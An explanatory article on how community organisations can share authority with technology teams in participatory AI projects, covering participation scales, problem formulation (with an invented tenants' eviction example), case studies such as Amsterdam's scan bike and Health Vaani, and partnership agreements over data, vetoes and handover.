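# Community organisations as co-leaders in the participatory design of AI systems

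## What does it mean for a community organisation to co-lead an AI project?

In some AI projects, a technology team and a community organisation run the work together. The technology team is a university group, company or volunteer group that supplies the technical skill. The community organisation, which may be a non-profit, grassroots group, association or local public service, works with the people the system is meant to help. It co-leads when it shares binding authority over the project's aims, money, data and release, as well as giving advice. Many of these projects are called "AI for social good", meaning AI applied to problems such as health, farming or disaster relief.

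Projects labelled "participatory" can differ widely in how much participants get to decide. *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, a 2021 briefing paper from the British innovation foundation Nesta, applies the term to both of the following cases. In 2019 the Qatar Computing Research Institute had a prototype that identified pictures of storm damage on social media. When Hurricane Dorian hit the Bahamas, volunteers from the Montgomery County Community Emergency Response Team spent two weeks checking the prototype's labels, which they could correct. In Zimbabwe, the co-founders of the Muonde Trust, a community research organisation, started a project themselves. Farmers in the Mazvihwa area were turning woodland pasture into cropland, and the trust helped decide what to build by working out with outside researchers what a computer model of that change should be for.

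The cases differ in how early the organisation joined and in how much it could decide. In practice, these do not always go together, although people often conflate them.

### The stages of a project

An AI project has roughly six stages, though teams often loop back:

- Ideation: the partners decide which problem to address and whether to use AI at all.
- Data: they choose what to record, then collect, clean and label examples.
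- Model: engineers pick a type of model, settle what it should optimise, and train it.
- Evaluation: people test the model and decide which of its errors matter.
- Deployment: an organisation puts the system to real use in its work, which is more than a pilot or a publication.
- Maintenance: somebody watches for errors, retrains the model when the data change and, in the end, switches it off.

Early involvement means taking part from the ideation stage, before anyone has fixed the problem or the kind of solution. But outsiders can join at almost any stage. *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* (Magana Arango and Shilton, 2025) reviews 95 projects, with examples ranging from role-play exercises that define a problem to audits of finished systems. In one of these projects, WeBuildAI, participants helped shape the model itself. Researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that passes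 donated food to people who need it, on an algorithm for matching donations to recipients. Participants scored the features that the algorithm should weigh, and later looked at pictures of the resulting models and picked the one closest to their beliefs.

### From the shop floor to AI

Participatory design is a tradition in which the people a system affects help design it and share power over it. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. *Participatory design that matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) describes it as a tool for workers and their unions when management was bringing computers onto the shop floor, and as a way to strengthen the weaker party when conflict loomed. Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* traces it from Kristen Nygaard's work with the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union to later projects such as DEMOS and UTOPIA, and connects all this work to the idea of industrial democracy.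 Much of the method also came from UTOPIA (1981 to 1985). In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker and Ehn recall low-tech prototypes and design sessions that involved users very early.

The partner in those projects was a trade union, which had members, a bargaining position and an existence independent of the research. So early involvement came with real power, and people had little reason to distinguish the two.

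AI projects seem to have adopted the methods of earlier participatory design more than the bargaining position it gave participants. Workshops and working groups are the most common methods in Magana Arango and Shilton's review, followed by interviews. According to *Co-Producing AI* (2025), most participatory efforts in AI still consult people in a single phase or for short-term input, and leave problem definition, deployment and later governance to experts.

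### Scales of participation

Researchers have tried to grade participation for more than half a century. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), from public planning, sets out the scale they cite most, which has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power.

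The important distinction for co-leadership is between the fifth and sixth rungs of Arnstein's ladder, placation and partnership. Under placation, citizens may advise, but powerholders keep the right to decide. Under partnership, citizens can negotiate and make trade-offs with powerholders, and on the top two rungs they hold most of the decision-making seats or have full managerial control. Arnstein objected that participation below partnership lets powerholders claim they considered all sides while only some sides benefit. Critics of AI projects now call this participation-washing.

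Nesta built a shorter scale for AI, with four levels. In consultation, people give input outside the development process, with no guarantee that it changes anything. In contribution, they do a bounded task within one stage, such as labelling data. The Dorian volunteers fit this level. In collaboration, people take part at several points and have some influence on the model's features, though they may not have helped set the problem. Nesta puts WeBuildAI at this level. In co-creation, the fullest level, outside partners help start and oversee the project and work on it throughout.

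Nesta's four levels of participation mix timing with authority. Nesta defines consultation by its weak influence, contribution by its short duration, and co-creation by both an early start and a share in oversight. It partly concedes the point, observing that the levels "say little" on the surface about whether participation shifts power, and that engagement at any level can matter if it shapes the technology.

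Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, pull more of the strands apart. They drew on nine traditions, from user-centred design to deliberation theory, and arrived at four questions to ask of any project:

- Why is participation needed? The reason may be instrumental (a better product, more legitimacy) or normative (people should have a say in what affects them).
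- What is on the table? Participants may rank options that experts wrote, or they may set the agenda.
- Who is involved? A project might want end users, a random sample of the public, or the people with most to lose.
- What form does participation take? A poll and a series of workshops are very different things.

Each answer falls on a spectrum of four modes. A team consults people when it asks for their preferences, and includes them when they deliberate over existing options. People collaborate when they help create the candidate designs, and they own the process when they shape its procedures and decide its outcome. A project can score high on one question and low on another, which a single ladder can't show. Delgado and colleagues offer the scheme as a description, and say that ownership isn't the right goal for every project.

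### What the 2023 count found

They then applied it to 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. The counts below are out of 80 unless the table gives another base.

| Question | Common | Rare or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Improve the user experience (80); fit the system to people's preferences and values (52) | Let participants shape the system's scope and purpose (8) |
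| What? | The user interface (80) | The type of model, its features, objective or decision thresholds (8); whether to use AI at all (0) |
| Who? | People whom the project leads identified and chose (74) | Groups reached through a relationship with the community (6); community members involved throughout (3) |
| How? | Eliciting preferences or values, for instance by survey, interview or role-play (68; 57 of these 68 did so only once) | Engaging the same people more than once (18); early discussion of the participatory process itself (0) |

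Delgado and colleagues describe the participatory AI practice published as of 2023 as largely consultative, and it is hard to read it any other way. Even the project teams that asked people about their values mostly did so only once.

The zero for ruling out AI should be read with care, because papers entered the corpus for describing the design of an AI system. A group that decided against AI would have written a different paper, or none. (In a 2024 summary of the work, also titled *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Yang and Delgado put this figure at 5%, but the paper itself reports no such project.) The 8 of 80 on scope and purpose is stronger evidence, since the search did not exclude such projects. However, it may have missed some community-led projects, because it covered computing conferences but not white papers and reports, where a non-profit leading its own project might well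 publish.

The paper also draws on interviews with 12 people who had co-written papers in the corpus, seven of them in academia. The interviewees wanted to give participants more power than they did, but deadlines, management targets, grant cycles and tenure requirements got in the way. Participants could often discuss only how to deploy the AI, because the decision to deploy it had already been made. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one interviewee said, adding that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that some participation is worse than none because it can exhaust people or displace more serious participation. These accounts come from the project teams, and other researchers have asked community organisations for theirs.

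### Later counts

Two newer collections look much more encouraging, and neither is a rerun of the 2023 study.

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) coded 37 projects on Delgado's spectrum. Nine fall under consult, 16 under include, 11 under collaborate and 10 under own, with another 8 where the documentation was too thin or the scale fitted badly. These add up to more than 37 because some projects carry several codes. Ten projects with some degree of ownership is many more than the handful in the earlier corpus, but the share in each mode reflects how Kim and colleagues searched. They looked for variety and stopped when new projects no longer showed new ways of recruiting people. Researchers began the recruitment in 24 projects and participants in 5, which is similar to the 2023 finding.

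Reviews can grade the same project differently. Sepsis Watch is a hospital tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Doctors proposed the project and secured its funding, and clinical leaders sat on its governing committee. Nesta grades it as co-creation, its highest level, but Kim and colleagues code the published study of the tool as "include", one step up from the bottom. Both give the Zimbabwean land model their top grade. Comparisons of totals across these reviews are likely to involve a fair number of disagreements like the one over Sepsis Watch.

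*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is the largest and latest collection. It maps 131 projects, including the 95 that Magana Arango and Shilton had gathered. It classifies 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance. Only 6 are public consultation, and 3 are co-governance, the type whose name sounds closest to co-leadership. It records participation in problem formulation for 85 projects, in evaluation for 57, in model training for 16 and in model development for 9.

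Different entry rules explain a good part of the gap between Mushkani's 85 of 131 and Delgado's 8 of 80, so the gap overstates how much the field changed in three years. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed some way for outsiders to influence decisions, and excluded mere user testing. Delgado and colleagues included any paper that used participatory techniques in design, even slightly. Mushkani warns against treating the numbers as estimates of how common any practice is. A record of participation in problem formulation also doesn't show whether participants could have insisted on a different problem. Delgado's 2023 figures are still the better guide to ordinary published practice, though they are now three years old.

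### Timing and authority

Crossing the two dimensions gives four kinds of project. All four examples come from Nesta's case studies.

| | Advisory: the technology team can overrule it | Binding: the team has to abide by it |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Project Jetson: refugees' accounts suggest what to put in a model | Muonde Trust: the organisation starts the project and helps set its goals |
| Late | Project Dorian: volunteers check the output of an existing classifier | Spanish-language Wikipedia: editors withdraw a model after an audit |

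Project Jetson was a United Nations tool for predicting the displacement of people in Somalia. Its team observed and interviewed Somali refugee communities, learned that goat prices changed with displacement, and added those prices to the model. The communities had a large effect on the system without having any authority over it. Nesta remarks that participants in this kind of research may not realise they are shaping an algorithm. Jetson is a borderline case of "early" involvement, because the interviews were part of the groundwork but informed the choice of data more than the choice of problem.

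The Wikipedia case, by contrast, shows a community using a late veto. Under a process known as ORES, engineers build content-moderation models for Wikipedia's language communities, and each community can withdraw its model. The Spanish-language editors did so when their own audit found an error. ORES also gives communities an early say, because they request the models.

Early advice and a late veto can't substitute for each other. Early advice can change what a project is about, but the team can still drop it under pressure from the grant or the deadline. With a late veto, the partner can stop a bad system but can only accept or reject what others designed, and by then everyone who put work in loses something if the partner refuses. The veto may still influence earlier decisions, because a team that knows its partner can block release has a reason to ask what the partner wants before building.

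Authority also comes in pieces. A decision right is the recognised authority to make or veto one particular choice, such as what a model predicts or whether to release it. An organisation may hold one such right and lack all the others, so "binding" in the table always means binding over something in particular. The Muonde Trust earns its place there by the breadth of what it shared in: the goals, the data, the contents of the model, and its later use in village discussions. (The model is a simulation of land use, and counts as AI only on Nesta's fairly broad definition.)

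### Why organisations are a separate case

In most of the 80 papers in the 2023 corpus, a project team picked the participants, usually for a single encounter. Someone in that position can give an opinion, but it is hard to see how they could hold a right to decide on a release two years later, when the team may no longer be able to contact them.

A community organisation can sign an agreement, receive a budget and assign somebody to attend the meetings, and it may already own what the project needs. Muonde's researchers had collected data for three decades before the modelling began, which gave the outside team a practical reason to listen to them. Magana Arango and Shilton point out that non-profits often have deep ties to the communities concerned, and their own reasons to want participation that leads to change.

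Community organisations also bring trust, which a technology team can't build on a project timetable. Working through organisations was the most common way to recruit participants in the corpus of Kim and colleagues. The five researchers they interviewed explained that they lacked the contacts and often the skills to approach people directly, and one observed that academics always inherit the history of what their university has done to a community. Organisations also provide continuity, because they are still there when a system needs attention after the hand-off. Three of the five researchers said that tools they had built for non-profits were no longer in use, in some cases because the researchers had moved to other universities and in others because the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete.

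An organisation that co-leads a project is still distinct from its community. The people the project should help are often neither the organisation's staff nor its members. In the Zimbabwean case, Nesta grades the trust's staff as co-creators but grades local residents lower. An organisation can also take part in a project without leading it. The researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed looked for partner organisations largely because partners could find them participants, and an organisation in that role may do a lot of work without deciding anything about the project.

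## What is decided at the ideation stage, and why does it matter who is present?

Before anyone can train a model, somebody has to turn a concern into a quantity that a computer can estimate, a step researchers call problem formulation. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe practitioners reworking vague goals into problems they can solve by predicting one variable, the target variable. For example, a bank looking for creditworthy borrowers might predict the probability that somebody will miss a payment (*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, 2023).

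Ideation looks like technical work, and mostly technical and business staff do it. Much of what they decide concerns the lives of the people their system will affect, but *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) observes that these staff often lack experience of those lives.

### The choices that come before training

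A hypothetical tenants' organisation works in a neighbourhood of 1,000 households and has enough volunteers to visit 100 of them. It wants to reach people who are about to lose their homes, and a university team offers to build a model that ranks households by risk.

The partners have to agree on what the problem is. A landlord can evict a family by filing a case in court, but also by changing the locks, shutting off the heating, or telling a family without a written lease to be gone by Friday. If the volunteers say "eviction" and the engineers take it to mean "court case", the project leaves out informal evictions from this stage on, probably without anyone noticing.

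Next they need a target variable, which depends on the data. Court filings come with dates and addresses. Informal evictions hardly appear anywhere except in the organisation's hotline records, which are patchy and contain much that callers said in confidence. An engineer with a deadline has good reasons to prefer the court data, but a model trained on them predicts filings, not informal evictions. Partners may well be absent when the engineer makes this choice. Mushkani found participation in data collection in 37 of 131 projects, fewer than half as many as for problem formulation.

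The partners also decide what action will follow a prediction. A volunteer might bring the household a leaflet about tenants' rights, or a lawyer might attend a hearing with them. This choice determines how far ahead the model has to predict and how serious a wrong prediction would be. It also affects how the partners measure success. They could count the filings they find, all the households in need they find, or the families who still have their homes a year later. The last measure is closest to what they care about, but it is also the hardest to collect.

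All of these decisions depend on whether to use AI at all. The organisation could instead ask schools and clinics to refer families, or spend the money on more visits. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, advises designers to define the problem with the people affected before assuming that a recommender is the answer. It is easiest to drop AI at this stage, while it is still only a plan.

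Each choice gets harder to undo as later choices depend on it. In the first week, the team can redefine the problem in a conversation. Once the team has signed an agreement for the court records, redefining the problem requires new data and perhaps another ethics review. After training, the team also has to build and test a new model, and by then the volunteers may have organised their week around the old one. The original definition can persist even if everyone acts in good faith, and a grant may have fixed it before the partners met.

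*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a study of a proposed wildfire risk tool in Los Angeles County, similarly argues for asking residents early. Once a prototype exists, their comments can improve its usability and explanations, but may have little effect on what the tool does or what data it collects. The researchers therefore showed residents concept materials while the design was still open. However, the materials already proposed an AI tool, so somebody had made one of the larger choices, whether to use AI, before residents saw them.

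### What the target does to the result

Suppose 80 of the 1,000 households face a court filing and another 120 face informal eviction. The university team trains one model on court filings and one on hotline records. For each model, it works out who the volunteers would reach if they visited the 100 highest-ranked households.

| | Filings model | Hotline model |
|---|---|---|
| Households with a court filing reached (of 80) | 60 | 35 |
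| Households facing informal eviction reached (of 120) | 5 | 45 |
| Visits to households facing neither | 35 | 20 |
| Share of filings found | 75% | 44% |
| Share of all 200 households in need found | 32.5% | 40% |

A team that tests both models against court records will find that the filings model scores 75% and the hotline model 44%, and will choose the filings model. But the hotline model does better across all households in need. More careful testing against the same records wouldn't reveal this, because the training and test data both omit the 120 informal evictions, which a volunteer who answers the hotline would know about on the first day.

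The hotline model may also be the wrong choice. Its records leave out people who have never heard of the hotline or who don't speak the language of whoever picks up. Visits may also do more good in some cases than in others. If a visit to a household with a court filing is worth *w* times a visit to one facing informal eviction, the filings model scores 60*w* + 5 and the hotline model 35*w* + 45, so the filings model is better when *w* is above 1.6. It could easily be higher than that if a lawyer can stop most court evictions while a visit seldom stops a landlord from changing the locks. Engineers can do this sum, but *w* has to come from people who know what the visits achieve and who can say whose need should come first.

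Martin and colleagues retell a similar case from American health care, in which an algorithm was meant to find patients with complex needs so that hospitals could give them extra care. Its designers used past spending as a stand-in for need. But African American patients had spent less because they had faced barriers to getting care, so the algorithm tended to rate them as lower-risk than they were. Martin and colleagues think African American community members with experience of the health system would probably have averted the mistake if they had helped formulate the problem. That is plausible, but nobody can rerun the project to check. Outside researchers found the error only after the algorithm was in wide use.

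### Ideas that fail before the first line of code

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of failure across 774 AI cases: 261 cases of harm, 64 common applications such as Siri, and 449 industry case studies. (The paper's introduction describes all 774 as cases of harm, which its own breakdown contradicts.) They left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, because they were interested in systems that did harm when used as intended.

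An "AI mismatch" is a gap between how well a model must perform to be useful and safe and how well it can realistically perform. Five researchers labelled possible causes in each case and grouped them in weekly meetings over a year. This produced seven three-by-three grids on which a team can place an idea before building it. The three main grids compare expected performance with required performance, expected performance with the severity of errors, and expected differences between groups with the importance of avoiding them. The other four help a team fill these in. They cover the quality of the data, factors the data miss, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily anyone can spot and fix an error.

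Many of the harmful systems needed high performance but reached only a moderate or good level. Saxena and colleagues often attribute the gap to poor data, missing factors or an unrealistic formulation of the problem. Their study is good evidence that flawed formulation is a recurring source of harm, but they don't count how many cases had each cause, so we can't estimate from it what share of failures begins with formulation.

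The most useful part for a would-be partner is a comparison of two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child reported as maltreated will enter foster care within two years, to help hotline workers decide whether to investigate. A high enough score requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. Hello Baby uses similar administrative records to predict whether a newborn will enter foster care by age three, and the county uses the prediction to offer parents voluntary support.

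The screening tool and Hello Baby make nearly the same predictions and differ mostly in the action that follows. A false alarm from the screening tool can lead to a family being investigated and, at worst, help to separate it, while one from Hello Baby leads to an offer the family doesn't need. Families that Hello Baby misses can still use services open to everyone. Hello Baby can therefore be useful with moderate accuracy, but the screening tool needs excellent performance, which Saxena and colleagues consider unlikely given the quality of its data and the factors missing from the data. They argue that the county could have seen this before building the screening tool.

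Perhaps so, but they filled in the grids knowing how both cases had turned out. It also matters who fills them in, because parents who have been through an investigation may rate the severity of a false alarm quite differently from a data scientist. Saxena and colleagues took advice from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers, and list no families or community groups among their advisers. The scheme also doesn't cover privacy violations, so a parent who objects to the county scoring newborns at all would have no grid on which to record the objection.

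### A method for formulating the problem together

Martin and colleagues propose a way to bring such people in, called community-based system dynamics. System dynamics is a way of modelling problems in which effects feed back on their causes, often after a delay. In the community-based version, people who live with the problem help build the model and learn to use the technique themselves. The process runs roughly as follows:

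1. The group describes the problem and names the things that change over time. In Martin and colleagues' example, which concerns lending, these include loans, payments, defaults and credit scores.
2. It draws a causal loop diagram, with an arrow for every supposed cause. A plus sign means that two things rise and fall together, and a minus sign that one falls when the other rises. Payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings the group more loans, which enlarges its pool of borrowers.
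3. It makes the diagram more exact by separating stocks, which accumulate, from flows, which fill or drain them. Borrowers are a stock: next year's number is this year's, plus people who receive loans, minus those who pay them off and those who default.
4. It runs the model as a computer simulation, to see whether the supposed causes produce believable behaviour and what an intervention might do.
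5. It uses the results to decide which interventions to put first and which data are worth collecting.

The diagram's main benefit is that it makes assumptions visible, so people can dispute them. In the health-care case, somebody would have had to draw an arrow from need to spending, and a patient could have pointed out that access to care also affects spending. In the invented tenants' project, a volunteer might add that once lawyers start attending hearings, some landlords change the locks instead of going to court. Filings would then fall, and a model retrained on them would assign fewer volunteers to those landlords' buildings. Families would keep losing their homes even though the court data showed an improvement.

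Martin and colleagues cite earlier uses of the method in ecology, public health and social work, but they didn't try it on a machine learning project, and they refer readers to a handbook for running the workshops. A companion paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), goes a little further and argues that participants should learn to define and negotiate what fairness means in their own setting. The method makes discussion better informed but doesn't establish who has the right to make which decisions, so a technology team could take part in every workshop and still train its model on court filings.

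### Early advice at Discord and in Amsterdam

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) has tested early involvement in two pilots. ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), which draws on both, tells developers to check that a system is needed before designing it. On the page introducing the framework, ECNL says engagement should have concrete outcomes, which can include discontinuing a product.

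One pilot was with Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. When ECNL (2023) announced the pilot, Discord was to lead it, and the partners had already decided that it would cover how Discord's safety team builds models and uses large language models to flag and moderate content and educate users. From June 2024 to February 2025, the partners consulted digital rights experts, moderation specialists and young people at events in cities including San Francisco and Taipei.

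ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) presents starting early as perhaps the most important lesson, because it let ECNL's advice influence several product areas. ECNL also says that it could only make recommendations, not decisions. Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* reports that the company heard, for instance, that teenage slang changes weekly and that friendly banter can look like abuse to an outsider. But it names no product change and says that the company was still reviewing the findings, so the evidence for influence is ECNL's own account.

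The record is clearer for Amsterdam, where the city's computer vision team was developing a "scan bike" with cameras and software that recognise objects in the street, such as building containers and scaffolding. According to the City of Amsterdam (2024), 862 people answered a survey on camera images in August 2023, and ten residents came to a kick-off meeting the following February. At design sessions from April to June, participants discussed four options for storing data, from extensive storage of images to keeping only the location of objects. The bike was on the street for an experiment in July.

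ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes a focus group of about 40 people, a panel of 15 that included critics of AI, and a participation budget of €30,000. It reports that the city changed how long it keeps data, what the scanning vehicle looks like, and when, where and how often it scans. Residents therefore affected both the data and how the city used the system. Focus group members also asked whether the scanner should exist at all, and the project team let them discuss it. But the city had chosen the scanner before they were involved, and technical work continued during the discussions.

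ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* concludes that both pilots confirmed the value of starting early. Neither had a comparison project that started late, and ECNL was judging a method it had helped to create. Both pilots also began after the largest of the choices described above had been made, although ECNL describes the work at Discord as starting at ideation.

### The option not to build

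Asking whether a system should exist is only useful if the answer can be no. Examples of communities rejecting part of a proposal are easier to find than examples of them rejecting all of it. *Participatory AI* (2025), a paper on Scandinavian cases, reports that discussions in the Wikinsert project led the community to reject automation in favour of a tool that assists people. It argues that this saved the cost of developing features nobody wanted. That inference is sensible, but the saving is hard to measure because nobody knows what the rejected version would have cost.

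Refusing AI altogether can be awkward for a community organisation. It may have joined for the project's funding or in the hope of getting a tool, and refusing could mean losing both. Some activists have doubts about using AI in any form for their work. If the partners want refusal to be a real option, they need at least one other costed plan, such as the tenants' organisation's extra visits, so that people can compare AI with something other than doing nothing.

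### Asking users after the prototype exists

The non-profit Wadhwani AI, by contrast, built a prototype of its chatbot Health Vaani before it sent user researchers to the communities it wanted to help. Health Vaani gives Indian frontline health workers medical information in Hindi, English or a mixture of the two, and Wadhwani AI lists 801 users in six states as of January 2026. Davies, in *AI Funders Conference*, retells a talk that the team gave in February 2026. Some workers were using the prototype much less than others, and the team began to worry that it might not work equally well for everyone. It then sent the researchers.

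The researchers soon replaced live demonstrations on phones with printed screens and paper mock-ups, which led to better conversations. They learned that workers found it hard to phrase their questions for a chatbot. The designers had assumed that users who got an unclear answer would rephrase the question, but many gave up. The research produced ideas for the app and for the support that workers would need alongside it. By then, though, the project was about improving a chatbot. Workers who had joined at ideation might have preferred something that didn't require them to compose questions, such as a phone line to a nurse, or they might equally have asked for the chatbot.

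### Can partners know what to ask for?

Health Vaani also supports the best objection to early involvement, that people can't know what to ask for until they have seen what AI can do. The team learned how workers reacted to an unclear answer because the workers had something to try. ECNL found at Discord that starting early leaves less concrete information to give participants and less clear direction.

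Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, had the same difficulty. They held two workshops, with eight and six members of the public, on AI agents, meaning systems that act on a person's behalf. Participants didn't share the researchers' understanding of "agent" or even of "artificial intelligence", so the researchers began with a short introduction, then worried that it had steered people. The participants made 14 models of imagined agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. The researchers needed a third workshop, with 43 people from government, industry and other sectors, to find out which of these agents might be feasible.

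Many of the early choices require little knowledge of AI, which makes the objection weaker than it looks. The tenants' volunteers don't need to understand a ranking model to know that landlords change locks, or that a family needs three days' warning to find a lawyer. Schneiders and colleagues asked their participants to imagine future technology, which is much harder than describing a problem they already have. Technology teams have a knowledge gap too. Saxena and colleagues cite research showing that design teams often struggle to find situations where AI can realistically be useful.

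When partners do need to see something, a team can show them before it commits. *FairTargetSim* (2024) describes a simulator that does this for target variables. The user defines two targets from real psychometric test data, and the software builds a model for each and shows how the models differ in fairness and performance. A version using filings and hotline calls would have let the tenants' organisation see the trade-off in an afternoon.

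Demonstrations have a drawback, however, because people tend to respond to what they are shown. The George Institute, a health research organisation, was developing a chatbot for community health workers in India. Its *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype (Part 2)* describes how the team had workers sort 120 printed questions by how often people asked them. Its *AI for Community Health Workers in India* describes a video of a prototype that ended by inviting workers to say what they would ask it. Inviting questions helps a team find out what a chatbot should know, but it is a poor way to learn whether anyone wants one.

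A team could reduce this effect by asking about the problem before showing any possibilities, and then showing several, at least one of them without AI. The objection is also a good reason to make some decisions twice. Partners could agree on a provisional target at the start, look at a rough prototype a few weeks later, and then decide again on the target and whether to continue, while changing course is still easy.

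## How can authority be shared over the life of a project?

A second decision after the prototype helps a community organisation only if the technology team has agreed in advance to abide by it. That agreement has to settle who controls the money and the data, who can stop the project, and who ends up with the finished system (the model, the code and the accounts that run them). Partners tend to divide these rights in one of five ways. The table shows the typical terms of each, but a contract can change any of them.

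| Arrangement | Money | Data | Veto | Finished system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation commissions a technology team | The organisation, which can pay in instalments | The organisation, which lends them for the job | The organisation, as the customer | The organisation, if the contract assigns it the code and model |
| The two hold a grant jointly | Both, though one usually administers it | Whoever collected them, under a sharing agreement | Either, over anything that needs both signatures | Shared, or owned by one and licensed to the other |
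| A steering group has binding votes | The host institution | The host institution | The group, over the matters its rules list | The host institution |
| An intermediary brokers the partnership | The intermediary or the technology team | Each side keeps its own until a contract changes that | Whoever the contract names, which may be nobody on the community's side | The technology team, unless it has promised a handover |
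| The community owns the institution that builds | The institution | The institution | Its members or board | The institution |

Some of the clearest written agreements come from health research with Indigenous communities, although they don't concern AI. Queensland's health department commissioned an evaluation of how one community took control of its primary health care. Gurriny, the Aboriginal health organisation involved, signed a research services agreement with a university centre. According to *Transitioning to Aboriginal community control of primary health care*, Gurriny owned the intellectual and cultural property it brought and whatever the research created. It also chaired the steering committee and could request changes to the analysis. Gurriny therefore had much of the control a client would usually have, even though the department was paying.

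Joint grants raise a practical problem, because a funder usually wants one institution to answer for the money. The Canadian programme described in *A community-driven and evidence-based approach to developing mental wellness strategies* gets round this by having the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health administer the funding, while an advisory circle in each First Nation decides on data collection tools, project staff and how to share what they learn. In Australia's Remote Food Security Project, two Aboriginal health organisations have representatives in the group that oversees the whole study. Local advisory groups formally approve and direct the work in their own communities, according to *Communities Setting the Direction for Their Right to Nutritious, Affordable Food*.

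PIONEER, a British hub that licenses hospital data to researchers, is the best example of binding votes. *Infrastructure and operating processes of PIONEER* calls the hub's Data Trust Committee "advisory", but PIONEER can't share data if the committee refuses a request. The committee aims for unanimity and otherwise needs 80% of its members in favour, so on a committee of ten, three objectors could block a release. Experts attend but don't vote. However, members apply as individuals, so no organisation is guaranteed a seat.

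An organisation that brokers participation may have no authority to share with the groups it brings in. ECNL brought outside groups to Discord but could only make recommendations. A community that owns the organisation building the system doesn't have to negotiate for a veto. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that develops its own speech technology, also writes its own data licence. *Participatory AI* adds that ownership should include a claim on the value created from the community's data and expertise, which a seat on a steering group doesn't provide.

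### One project from first conversation to maintenance

Take the invented tenants' organisation again. Suppose the university holds the grant, and a steering group has three members from each side. A co-led version of the project might run like this:

| Stage | Decision | Who decides | Document | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conversations | What the problem is, and whether to use AI | Both partners | Partnership agreement | They part, and each keeps its own data |
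| Data | Which records to use, and for what | The organisation, for its hotline records | Data licence | The records stay where they are |
| Model | What to predict, and which errors matter most | The organisation sets the target; the engineers choose the method | Signed specification | The engineers build both versions, and the steering group compares them |
| Pilot | Whether to continue | Steering group | Stopping rule | The pilot pauses |
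| Deployment | Whether to release the system, and who may see the list of households | The organisation | Release approval | No release |
| Maintenance | When to retrain, repair or switch off | The organisation; the university does repairs until an agreed date | Handover plan | The organisation returns to the last version it approved, or works without the model |

Partners can easily neglect the last column while they are getting on. *How Can Primary Health Care System and Community-Based Participatory Research Be Complementary?* advises partners to settle at the start how they will resolve conflicts, perhaps by consensus on some matters and majority vote on others. But a steering group with three members from each side can tie, which leaves the default in place. If a release needs a majority, a tie favours whoever wants to wait. During maintenance, the same rule works against the tenants'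 organisation, because a tie over a repair would leave a faulty model running. It is therefore better for new uses to wait until the partners agree, and for a disputed system to go back to its last approved version.

The partnership agreement can be fairly short. *Leveraging Population Health Expertise to Enhance Community Benefit* describes a memorandum between a university and community groups in Brooklyn that covered programme development, data sharing and publications, and set the expectation that community partners would be co-authors. In *COACT*, a roadmap for language technology drawn from published advice, Petti, Claus and colleagues recommend that the partners first decide together whether to build anything, and then agree on roles, a timeline and long-term upkeep before development starts. They also recommend a data agreement, preferably written, in a language that suits the people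 concerned.

Partners often leave data ownership out of their agreements. *Community-Based Participatory Intervention Research with American Indian Communities*, a review of health intervention studies, found that more than a third of them mentioned no formal or informal agreement about who owned or could share the data. The tenants' organisation needs such an agreement because its callers spoke in confidence. It should raise the matter before the university accepts the grant, because funders often require open data. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024) warns that this requirement can conflict with a community's need to restrict who uses its data and how.

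Where the records are stored affects who can control them. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* gives the example of an American genetics database that only federal employees may govern because it belongs to a federal agency. If the hotline records stay on the organisation's own server and the engineers train the model there, the organisation can end the engineers' access by closing an account. That wouldn't remove what the model has already learned, so the licence should also cover what happens to the model if the organisation withdraws.

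A stopping rule states what would end or pause the project, and the partners agree on it before anyone has results to defend. About 200 of the neighbourhood's 1,000 households are at risk, so 100 random visits would reach about 20 of them. On paper, 100 visits guided by the hotline model reached 80. The partners might agree to stop if the pilot's first 100 visits reach fewer than 50, or if a landlord gets the list. *Co-Producing AI* suggests asking at deployment how long a model stays valid and what should trigger a rollback or redesign.

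The agreement also has to cover what happens if the project ends early, which seems to be common. In *Come to us first*, Lin (2024) found that only two of the 14 partnership projects she studied had reached deployment. If the tenants' project ends after the pilot, somebody still has to delete or return the records, and the organisation may want the code so that another team can continue.

If the system survives, the handover plan should contain passwords, retraining instructions, a budget and the name of someone to call for help. Petti and colleagues point out that local people may not want to maintain a system, but should have the option and the technical support to do so. Other fields have put similar duties in writing. *Design and methods of the Adult Inuit Health Survey 2007–2008* reports that regional committees agreed memoranda covering long-term data storage and what researchers owed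 participants and communities afterwards.

### PACT: the community defines "good"

All of these documents depend on an idea of what the project is for. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that only the people a system affects can say whether it does social good. Their framework, PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies), uses the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to give those people a vocabulary for making that judgment.

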